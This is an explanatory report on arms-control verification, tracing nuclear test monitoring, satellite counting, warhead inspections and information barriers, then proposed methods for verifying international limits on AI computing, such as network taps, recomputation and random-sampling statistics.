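The Vienna organisation replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). On 17 February it added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, both far too weak for anyone to determine their cause with confidence. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies the recording station as PS23 in Kazakhstan. The two statements are compatible because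 the first was about whether the network had identified a nuclear test, and the second was about what it had detected.

The American government put the magnitude at 2.75. The formula for the Soviet site in Kazakhstan gives a yield of about 5 tons for an explosion of that magnitude in direct contact with the rock. If a cavity in hard rock had reduced the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the yield would have been 100 to 200 tons. The American claim is therefore physically possible, but this calculation applies the formula far below the magnitudes of the explosions used to derive it, and it assumes that the event was an explosion.

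NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that runs several of the network's stations, also found a small signal from the region of Lop Nur, China's former test site. Its compression waves were strong relative to its shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But earthquakes can look the same, especially when only one good station records them, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in satellite images. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), no other government had confirmed the charge. The United States may have secret evidence, but the public evidence does not establish that China carried out a test.

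Inspectors might have been able to settle the question in 2020, but they could not go because the treaty was not in force. Eight of the 44 countries that must ratify it before it takes effect, including the United States and China, had not done so. Inspectors would also have had trouble deciding where to look. The coordinates that the CTBTO published for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, too far for a single inspection area to include both.

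In August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief warned that any new test could set off an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The explosion, in a tunnel, imitated a decoupled nuclear test of the kind that the United States accuses China of conducting (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

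A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns*, reported that the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. If the visits included Lop Nur, American specialists could examine the ground there without waiting for the treaty to enter into force, but they would see only what China agreed to show them.

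## Satellites, warhead inspections and the cost of being watched

In the test-ban talks, arguments about the accuracy of monitoring were hard to separate from Soviet fears of spying. Satellites and warhead inspections help to distinguish the two issues. Satellites photographed missile silos whether or not the owner agreed, and the United States and the Soviet Union relied on them to verify their first limits on strategic weapons, in 1972. Instruments that inspect nuclear warheads, which need the owner's permission, have worked in trials since 1989, but no treaty has used them to confirm that a warhead is genuine.

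### Counting silos from orbit

In August 1960 an American aircraft caught a capsule of film parachuting down from a Corona reconnaissance satellite. The film covered more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. In 1962 the Soviet Union asked the United Nations to condemn spying from space, but it dropped the demand in 1963, by which time it had its own satellites. According to a study of verification from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, intelligence technology had substantially outpaced the laws and institutions for regulating it.

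Nixon and Brezhnev signed the two SALT I agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptor launchers at each. The five-year Interim Agreement froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and capped missile launchers on submarines.

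The agreements limited launchers because satellites could count them. Silos are large, take many months to build and cannot move, and missile submarines spend months in a shipyard. But a photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads the missile carries. The United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and the agreements let both countries add thousands of warheads without building another silo. In 1970 American negotiators had proposed a ban on such missiles with on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union refused. LASL (1971), a study by the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, examined how inspectors might count a missile's warheads with radiation detectors, how intrusive this would be, and how the host country might defeat it.

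Each government was to check the other by "national technical means", a phrase that avoided mentioning satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately hide things from it. Neither side gave up much by promising this, since the satellites would pass overhead anyway, and each gained grounds for complaint. When the United States put shelters over some of its silos during rebuilding work in the 1970s, Soviet officials objected in the joint commission on compliance, and the Americans later made the shelters smaller.

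The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in August 1972, without any public demonstration of the satellites that would verify it. The US government did not admit that it photographed the Soviet Union from space until President Carter said so in October 1978. This secrecy did not prevent agreement because each government needed to convince only itself and its own legislature that its satellites worked.

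In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) credit satellites with making SALT I possible. They compare the agreement with a 1964 American proposal to freeze the numbers of American and Soviet missiles and bombers. The United States wanted inspectors at weapons plants, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials privately doubted that their own country could accept such inspections, because inspectors might learn about warheads and the devices that help warheads get past defences.

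Satellite monitoring explains what SALT I limited better than it explains the agreement's timing. The United States had already been counting Soviet launchers by satellite for three years when the 1964 freeze proposal failed. A freeze then would have left the Soviet Union far behind, but by 1972 it had more land-based launchers than the United States. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the ABM Treaty's supporters managed to pursue disarmament, stability and national advantage at once. People who disagreed about the purpose of arms control could therefore support the same treaty. Good monitoring made that bargain safer, but their reasons for wanting it were political.

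Satellites also could not settle disputes over what a treaty's terms meant. The Interim Agreement barred converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the two sides never agreed on what counted as heavy. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that Soviet negotiators left such terms vague to protect weapons they were developing. The foundation was a conservative critic of the talks, but the vagueness was a real weakness, because an analyst could measure a silo from a photograph and still not know whether the missile in it was legal.

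### A warhead on the Black Sea

By the late 1980s the two countries were negotiating deeper cuts in strategic weapons, in talks that led to the 1991 START treaty. Nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships were a major obstacle. They were small, and satellites could not distinguish them from cruise missiles with conventional warheads.

The Soviet government wanted to limit these missiles and said that inspectors could verify a limit. According to Fetter and von Hippel's *The Black Sea Experiment* (1990), the US government was ahead in these weapons and felt no urgency. The US government argued that a country could make and store such small missiles without being noticed, so no one could verify a limit. The US Navy also refused to let Soviet officials inspect its ships, or to accept any arrangement that would reveal which ships carried nuclear weapons. Many foreign ports objected to nuclear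 weapons, so the Navy would neither confirm nor deny having them aboard.

On 5 July 1989 the Soviet government let a team from the Natural Resources Defense Council, the group behind the seismic stations in Kazakhstan, examine a warhead on the cruiser *Slava* off Yalta. Neither superpower had knowingly let outsiders bring a high-resolution gamma-ray detector so close to one of its warheads before. The physicists placed the detector, which contained a 150-cubic-centimetre germanium crystal, on the missile launcher, directly above the warhead. Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays at its own set of energies, so measuring those energies can show which isotopes are present.

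About ten minutes of measurement gave clear peaks for uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) estimated in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* that the same equipment could probably have identified them from four metres away. Soviet scientists tried other methods. One group failed to detect the warhead with a large array of sodium iodide detectors on a passing ship. Another flew a helicopter carrying neutron counters, a system called "Sovietnik" in *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009). It detected the warhead from as far away as 76 metres, where only about one neutron a second from it was reaching the counters.

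This was an easy target because the launcher stood above deck and had no shielding. Critics of the experiment pointed out that a navy could shield its warheads, keep them below deck or store them on shore. *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990) likewise estimates a detection range of tens of metres for ordinary warheads, but only for those without shielding.

The American physicists concluded that their measurements had revealed no sensitive design information, but they had learned more than whether a warhead was present. Traces of uranium-232 showed that the Soviet Union recycled uranium from its reactors into weapons. The weakness of another signal showed that all the uranium was highly enriched, and the strength of the low-energy rays showed that almost no heavy metal lay between the uranium-235 and the detector. These details would not let anyone copy the bomb,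 but they show why a weapons laboratory would hesitate to give foreign inspectors the full readings.

### A box that answers yes or no

An information barrier is meant to solve this problem. Inspectors put a closed container into a shielded measuring system, whose detectors take full readings. A computer inside compares the readings with limits both sides have agreed on, and the inspectors see only a light indicating yes or no.

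The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed such a system under the Trilateral Initiative, which began in 1996. The two countries wanted to place plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons under permanent international monitoring. Some of this material was still in secret shapes, and ordinary IAEA measurements would have revealed too much. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear powers from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons, so the United States and Russia could not show weapon designs to an international agency.

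Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the participants first looked for an instrument that could measure freely without being able to detect anything secret, and found none. They also decided that the system would check only that a container held weapons plutonium, not that the object inside was a warhead. This was easier and did not require a genuine warhead for comparison.

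The system checked whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum (Mayhew, 2021, *Verification Is Possible*). A gamma-ray detector was used for the first two checks. Plutonium counted as weapons-grade if it contained at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.

Determining the mass of the plutonium required two measurements. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously and releases several neutrons at once, so counting these bursts shows how much of it is present. If the neutron count indicates 120 grams of plutonium-240 and the gamma-ray measurement indicates that this isotope makes up 6 per cent of the plutonium, the total is 2 kilograms. The inspectors would learn only that the total was above the minimum. If they could repeat the test with any minimum they chose, they could halve the range of possible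 masses each time, and ten tests would narrow it about a thousandfold. Fixing the minimum in advance for each facility prevented this.

Getting both sides to trust the same equipment was harder. If the IAEA supplied it, Russian or American security officials would want to take it apart using undisclosed methods, and might never return it or explain why they had rejected it. If the host supplied it, inspectors could not be sure that its green light was reliable. The participants agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but were still working out how when the initiative ended in 2002.

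Shea recalls that the two countries were close to accepting a model agreement by November 2001. It would have kept the material under monitoring indefinitely, whereas under existing voluntary arrangements they could withdraw it at will. But the new Bush and Putin administrations had less interest in the project. In a later conference abstract, Shea wrote that the administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away". In its final report, the working group said it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. But Mayhew lists several unresolved issues, including trust in the equipment, costs and the conditions for releasing material from monitoring. Cost was probably not decisive, since one unofficial estimate was only $10 million a year.

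In Mayhew's view, governments do not fund the technical work without political interest, and when that interest arrives the tools are not ready. American and Russian laboratories did keep working on the box, and in 2009 they demonstrated a prototype that shut itself down if opened. The demonstration satisfied Russian security officials. The two governments were negotiating the New START treaty that year, and they finished it without using the box. The treaty limited deployed strategic warheads and did not cover stored plutonium, so the box would have been of little use to it, but the working prototype did not lead the governments to widen the treaty either.

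### Later trials

Britain and Norway tested whether a state without nuclear weapons could take part in inspections. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they swapped roles. The Norwegians played a nuclear power dismantling an imaginary bomb, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. In a second exercise, in Britain in 2010, they practised admitting inspectors to a sensitive site under escort. They also built an information barrier together, with simple electronics that each country could examine. They showed that inspectors could use seals, tags and measurements to follow an object through dismantlement. But the inspectors still had no independent way to tell whether the object had been a real weapon at the start, or whether they could trust equipment that had been in the host's possession.

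The basic weakness of attribute tests like these is that any large enough lump of weapons plutonium will pass. A more demanding test compares the object with a known warhead, called a template, but recording the template creates a secret file that somebody has to guard. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that avoids creating this file. It borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

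Neutrons would pass through the warhead onto a grid of detectors. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with N − T counts, where N is the agreed total and T is the number the template warhead would add at that point. An identical warhead adds T, so the detector reads N. Every detector then shows the same total apart from random noise, so the result contains no picture of the warhead. A different object leaves some totals too high or too low.

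The host could cheat by loading detectors with counts that suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which set of loaded detectors goes with the template and which goes with the object under test. A set prepared for the fake has an even chance of ending up with the template, where it would give the wrong totals. The chance of cheating undetected for ten rounds is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand.

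In 2016 researchers at Princeton tested the comparison with blocks of steel and aluminium, and could tell when the pattern had changed. A group at MIT later tried a related method on mock-ups containing depleted uranium. Neither test used a real warhead. Inspectors would also need some reason to believe the template was genuine, which they might get by choosing it themselves from a missile on duty.

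Treaties have used radiation detectors for simpler jobs that did not require proof that a warhead was real. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors did this by measuring neutrons from the missiles' warheads. New START, which expired in February 2026, let inspectors count covered objects on the front of a missile and treated each one as a warhead unless the host showed that it was not nuclear.

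### When better monitoring makes a deal less safe

Coe and Vaynman argue that, in general, states refuse to be inspected because inspection can prove their compliance but also reveals things a rival could use in a war or an arms race. They use this to explain why rivals seldom make arms control deals, even though they should often prefer one that leaves them in the same relative position for less money. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain it, because a state can prove its compliance by opening itself to inspection.

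In their model, one state may secretly arm and the other may monitor it. Leaving out a small correction for the delay in future gains, the first state will keep a deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that monitors notice an effort that has not yet succeeded, S what the deal saves the two sides, G the gain from arming successfully and k the cost of trying. The right-hand side is what a cheat can expect to gain, and the left-hand side is the most it can expect to lose when the deal collapses.

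Suppose S is 5, G is 40, k is 1 and λ is 10 per cent. Monitors must then have at least a 56 per cent chance of noticing an attempt, a minimum that Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If λ rises to 12 per cent, the requirement rises to about 73 per cent. Weapons that a country can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

The model also has a security requirement, which sets a maximum on how intrusive monitoring can be. As monitoring becomes more intrusive, the monitoring state learns more about its rival's weaknesses, and at some point it would gain more by exploiting them than by keeping the deal. If this maximum is below the minimum, no level of inspection satisfies both states. If monitoring reveals nothing useful for fighting, there is no maximum, and in the model the two states will always reach a deal, however tempting it is to cheat.

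If this last result held in practice, engineers could produce agreements just by inventing inspections that reveal only whether a state is complying. The result assumes that both states see the weapons mainly as an expensive way to compete with each other. In 1963 the American Joint Chiefs wanted nuclear tests for their own sake, and in 1999 senators worried about the reliability of ageing warheads. Neither objection was about what Soviet or Russian inspectors might see. A state may also want weapons because of a third country that has not signed. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opposition is a problem only because the trade-off prevents inspections thorough enough to satisfy hawks. That is true of some hawks, but others want the weapons however thorough the inspections are.

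The historical evidence for the trade-off is strong. Between the world wars, naval powers limited battleships without inspections because spies and newspapers could see a battleship under construction. They could not agree on limits for armies and aircraft, which would have required inspectors. British officials feared that inspectors would discover how little war material Britain had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

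Iraq in the 1990s is a more extreme example. Its government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at presidential palaces and at the security office that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him, and in captured recordings, Iraqi officials worry that the inspectors' demands will endanger the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about inspection is plausible, but the claim about the war is less certain because Washington also wanted Saddam removed from power.

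The theory is harder to test than these examples suggest. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that does not show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Nobody has a measure of the trade-off that doesn't rely on what governments said when they refused inspections, and a government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always cite the risk of spying. The model also assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm. Its results still hold if there are a few, but many would make a deal harder to sustain. Test-ban negotiators faced this problem because hundreds of earthquakes a year could have been mistaken for nuclear tests.

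The trade-off also depends on the weapon's physical form. A missile silo is separate from civilian sites, but a fermenter that could grow biological weapons may be in a vaccine factory full of commercial secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) develops the theory for technologies with both military and civilian uses, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) extends it to AI data centres. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) want data-centre checks that keep models, data and code confidential.

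### After detection

The model assumes that a state caught cheating will lose the benefits of the deal. Fred Iklé, a RAND strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, doubted this. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state from cheating unless the consequences outweigh the gains. He made the same point the following year in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?"

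*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) sets out Iklé's answer. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget violations, and thought the injured country might choose not to react in order to protect its other policies. It could rebuild the forces it had given up, but that would leave the cheat no worse off than if there had been no agreement. Since the cheat would gain if nobody noticed or responded, governments that wanted to deter cheating would have to be ready to do more than rebuild, by spending more on defence and accepting a more dangerous arms race.

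When both sides go back to arming, the cheat loses more in the model than in Iklé's account. It is a real punishment in the model because the deal was saving both states money. Iklé's argument is stronger where the cheat has already gained a lead, or where the injured government does not want to admit that its treaty has failed.

In 1983, American satellites detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to guide a national missile defence. The Soviet government said that the radar was for tracking objects in space. It agreed to dismantle the radar only in September 1989, under Gorbachev, and publicly admitted the violation the following month. The satellites had detected the violation, but correcting it took six years and a new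 Soviet leadership. The case is one of four in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a study of how states respond to violations.

Iklé also wrote that the public has to see evidence of a violation as authoritative and impartial. Roberts notes that American allies came to doubt Washington's claims, partly because the Reagan administration failed to prove its charge that Soviet forces and their allies had used chemical and biological weapons in Asia. An information barrier makes an inspection acceptable by hiding the detector's readings, but it could make such disputes worse. If the box shows a red light, the inspectors have no readings to publish and the host can blame a faulty detector, which weakens the case for acting on the result.

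### Where less intrusive inspection helped

If Coe and Vaynman are right, demonstrations should help most when they reduce the harm that inspections do to the country being inspected. The INF Treaty is the best evidence for this. In the early 1980s American negotiators demanded the right to inspect Soviet missile facilities anywhere, at any time. They later realised that Soviet inspectors would gain the same access to American factories, and the CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

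From 1986 the Americans worked on a narrower plan, under which inspectors would stay at the gates of a single missile factory and check what came out. Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, built a full-scale site to test the equipment. A scanner would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing details of other missiles. American experts explained the method to their Soviet counterparts, and the two countries signed the treaty in December 1987.

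Soviet politics had also changed. Gorbachev's colleagues concluded that their generals opposed inspection largely to hide disorder in the armed forces. In April 1987 Gorbachev offered more access than Washington was willing to grant in return. The less intrusive inspection plan may therefore have reassured the Americans more than the Russians. Like the joint nuclear tests of 1988, it helped turn a limit both leaders already wanted into rules their officials could accept.

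SALT I supports the theory of the trade-off but provides little evidence about demonstrations, because neither government had to show the other that its cameras worked. Satellites could already observe both countries, so signing exposed almost nothing more, even though satellites did not make observation less revealing.

The warhead trials are the clearest failure, because no agreement followed in the decades after the first prototypes, even though information barriers greatly reduced what inspectors would learn. This was partly because the problem of how to trust the equipment remained unsolved, so officials could still fear that it was secretly leaking information. But the Trilateral Initiative stopped when two new governments lost interest, not because a test had gone wrong.

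A less revealing instrument in the Black Sea experiment would not have met the US Navy's main objection, because the Navy wanted to hide whether a ship carried nuclear weapons at all. Even a yes-or-no reading would have revealed that. START did not limit nuclear cruise missiles at sea, and the two governments only promised to declare how many they planned to deploy. In September 1991, two months after signing START, President Bush announced that the United States would remove these missiles from its ships and submarines. Gorbachev announced a matching withdrawal in October, and neither government asked to inspect the other's ships.

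## Verifying AI computing: methods and demonstrations

Satellite photographs can show a large data centre but not what its chips are computing. To check compliance with a limit on AI, inspectors would need access closer to the kind that states refused in the nuclear talks, in data centres that hold commercial as well as military secrets.

### What inspectors would have to find out

Depending on its rules, an agreement might require inspectors to find out where AI chips are, whether the chips are training a model or only running one, which model they are running, and whether a state has undeclared data centres. For example, to enforce a rule that only safety-tested models may run, inspectors would have to identify the model running on the chips.

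An agreement could set a limit as a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as an amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Negotiators could set the threshold as a total number of arithmetic operations, which limits the size of a training run, or as operations per second, which limits the size of a cluster of chips. Inspectors would have to check all computing above the threshold. Negotiators would also have to decide which chips count. *How to Catch a GPU* considers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether someone could cheat using consumer graphics cards.

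A limit on computing becomes less effective over time, unlike a limit on explosive yield. Chips get faster and algorithms more efficient, so a violator needs less hardware each year to reach the same prohibited capability. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot prevent violations indefinitely. They see it mainly as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

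In their scheme, the prover (the party under inspection) declares its large data centres and what it uses them for. The verifier (the party doing the checking) then has to confirm four claims:

- The chips really did the work that the prover declared.
- That work complies with the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no large undeclared data centres.

"Large-scale" here means using thousands of high-end chips for several months. A cheat will look for the claim that is easiest to fake, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check. If inspectors could catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, a well-informed cheat would build a hidden data centre.

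### Six layers

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and described six sets of methods, which they call layers. Each layer could in principle check all four claims on its own, so a cheat who defeated one would still have to get past the others.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips record their own activity and sign the record | Basic versions are common, but secure ones may require new chips |
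| Network taps | Separate devices copy or fingerprint the data passing between chips | Some versions could fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signs, and trusted chips check whether the declared work accounts for them | Could fit existing chips, but with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Ready to use, with uncertain results |
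| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Well established, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another's AI work | Already in use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people would need the least preparation. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched team, which could shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering.

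Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably evade the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Security features in the chips would give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but they are the hardest to trust because the verifier may distrust the companies that designed and made them. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

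*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates power monitoring, rough classification of workloads and physical inspection as usable now. It lists the methods a treaty would need most, such as counting operations on the chip and proving how a model was trained, as still in research. The rating for power monitoring means only that engineers could install the meters, which might still fail to catch a cheat.

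*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculated how much hidden computing a record of power use would fail to rule out. For NVIDIA's A100 chips, the worst-case figure was 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity, so the power record alone set no useful limit. A cheat who matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41 per cent. Power records are much more useful if the verifier can also rerun the declared work under known conditions, which reduced the figure to about 6 per cent in the most favourable case.

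### Cankaya's design, step by step

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for combining taps with recomputation, though nobody has built the complete system. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the plan as a working draft and asked specialists to point out its mistakes.

The design is for two rival states with first-rate hackers. The prover may try to cheat, and the verifier may try to steal the prover's models. Cankaya wants the system to catch even an approved model doing forbidden work, such as running a covert influence campaign. The total amount of computing used would not reveal this, so the system has to record individual pieces of work.

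Suppose that a user sends a question to a chatbot.

1. The question enters a group of servers through a cable, and the answer leaves through the same cable. A network tap on the cable divides the traffic into chunks and computes a hash of each one. A hash is a short number that serves as a fingerprint. Any change to the data would change the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.
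2. Both parties receive the hashes. The prover keeps the data and writes a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work. The verifier learns nothing about the content, but the prover can no longer substitute different data without the hashes failing to match.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover must then load the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre.
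4. These computers check the data against the hashes, reconstruct the question and answer, and run the declared model on the question again. If they get the same answer, they check the work against the rules, for example whether the model is on the approved list.
5. The prover, the verifier and a third party each supply at least one of the computers. A result leaves the building only if the computers agree. When nothing is wrong, the result may consist of nothing more than the hashes that the verifier asked about.

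If the prover cannot produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the work or there may be a technical fault, so the parties have to investigate. They also have to investigate if the computers' results differ from one another.

Companies already use network taps for other purposes. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 of them in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its traffic. A tap used to verify a treaty would also have to produce hashes that both sides trust, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for such a tap.

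Inference is easier to monitor than training. A group of a few hundred chips can run a model while exchanging only modest amounts of data with the outside. In a large training run, many more chips constantly exchange enormous volumes of data. To monitor it, engineers would have to either treat the whole cluster as one group, or build taps for much faster connections and record only random samples of the traffic.

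The system works only if data cannot get around the taps, so it also needs guards, cameras and occasional inspections. Cankaya thinks engineers could limit the data passing through hidden channels to an amount too small to be useful to a large AI project, but could not close the channels completely.

### Why the two sides do not share a trusted chip

A simpler system would use one monitoring chip that both governments had inspected and approved, but Cankaya advises against trying to build it. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any parts, and such a change is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. The designers of information barriers for warheads faced the same problem, and Cankaya writes that 30 years of their work has produced mutually trusted electronics only for very simple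 tasks.

In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own computers, and the parts both must trust are simple enough to inspect. One is a fibre splitter, which in its simplest form is two strands of glass fused together so that light from one cable continues down two. It contains no electronics that a manufacturer could sabotage.

Splitters let each side check the other. The verifier's tap handles the prover's secret traffic, so the prover might fear that the tap leaks more than hashes. One splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends, which the prover checks against hashes computed from its own data. The prover also passes the outgoing signal through its own equipment, which removes anything hidden in the timing or the light itself. A second splitter then sends a copy of the result back to the verifier's device, which can confirm that the prover has not altered the hashes.

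Rerunning a large AI model requires fast, complicated chips that a government may not be able to trust even when it owns them. The design therefore pairs each fast machine with a small, simple computer that its owner does trust. The small computer sends the inputs to the fast machine and compares the result with the answer the prover declared. It withholds the declared answer from the fast machine so that a sabotaged machine cannot copy it to fake a match.

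This is a promising way to decide whose equipment to use, which the Trilateral Initiative had not fully settled when it ended. But the prover would still have to let a rival's computer process secret data inside the prover's own building. The prover could accept almost no leakage from the room, since even a few bits might matter. Someone could rig a device to leak data one bit at a time through deliberate failures, so the parties would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate before they investigated.

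### When honest work does not match

Recomputation works best if a model always gives exactly the same answer to the same question, which is not the case on today's AI systems. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the other 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

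AI chips do billions of such additions, in an order that depends on, among other things, the type of chip, the software version, how the prover has divided the model among its chips, and how many users' requests the chips process together. The resulting rounding differences are usually tiny, but a language model chooses each word or part of a word based on the ones before it, so if rounding changes one word, the rest of the answer may be different.

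Cankaya proposes that the prover record everything that affects the order of the additions, so that the verifier can reproduce the rounding exactly. Of these factors, only the number of requests in each group changes while a model is running, and the prover can log that as a single number. The prover would also have to avoid calculations whose order depends on which part of a chip finishes first. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reproduction on a model with 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), but the software is not yet efficient and leading models are far larger.

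The other approach is to accept small differences and test whether the rerun is close enough to the original. DiFR, a statistical test for this purpose, can detect some changes to a model, such as storing its parameters less precisely to save computing. How much difference to allow is partly a policy decision, because a loose limit lets a cheater make small changes or hide data in the differences, while a strict limit will sometimes fail honest work.

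### How few checks are enough

Rerunning everything would take at least as much computing as the original work, so the verifier checks a random sample. Suppose that a fraction p of the recorded items is illicit and the verifier checks n of them. The chance that any one item is legitimate is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are legitimate is (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore

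1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.1 per cent of the items are illicit and the verifier checks 3,000, it has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one illicit item, because the chance that all 3,000 are legitimate is 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent.

| Items checked | Chance of detection if 1% is illicit | Chance of detection if 0.1% is illicit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
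| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The formula does not include the total amount of work, so 3,000 checks give the same confidence for a very large fleet of chips as for a small one. But in Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1 per cent of its work is still 17 million requests, or about the full output of 200 chips. To rule out a share of 0.01 per cent with the same confidence, the verifier would need about 30,000 checks.

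The chance of detection also grows as checks accumulate. A verifier who makes 300 a day has only a 26 per cent chance of catching a 0.1 per cent violation on any one day, but a 95 per cent chance over ten days if the cheating continues. A state that wants to stay in the agreement while breaking it has to avoid detection every time. But detection deters it only if the consequences of getting caught are serious enough, as Fred Iklé argued about arms control in general.

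The formula assumes that a check never misses a violation. If checks catch only half of the illicit items they examine, 3,000 checks give a 78 per cent chance of detection, not 95. The formula also doesn't account for how much computing each item represents. If the prover recorded a huge training run as a single item, a random sample would almost certainly miss it, so the prover has to record the work in pieces of similar size.

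The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a technical fault causes one item in a thousand to fail to match, 3,000 checks at a site where nobody has cheated have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one mismatch. These mismatches could cause the same trouble as unidentified earthquakes did in the test-ban talks. A cheat could also blame a real violation on a fault. Cankaya wants the parties to find the common faults in advance and agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations to decide whether a mismatch was an error or cheating, but does not specify the details.

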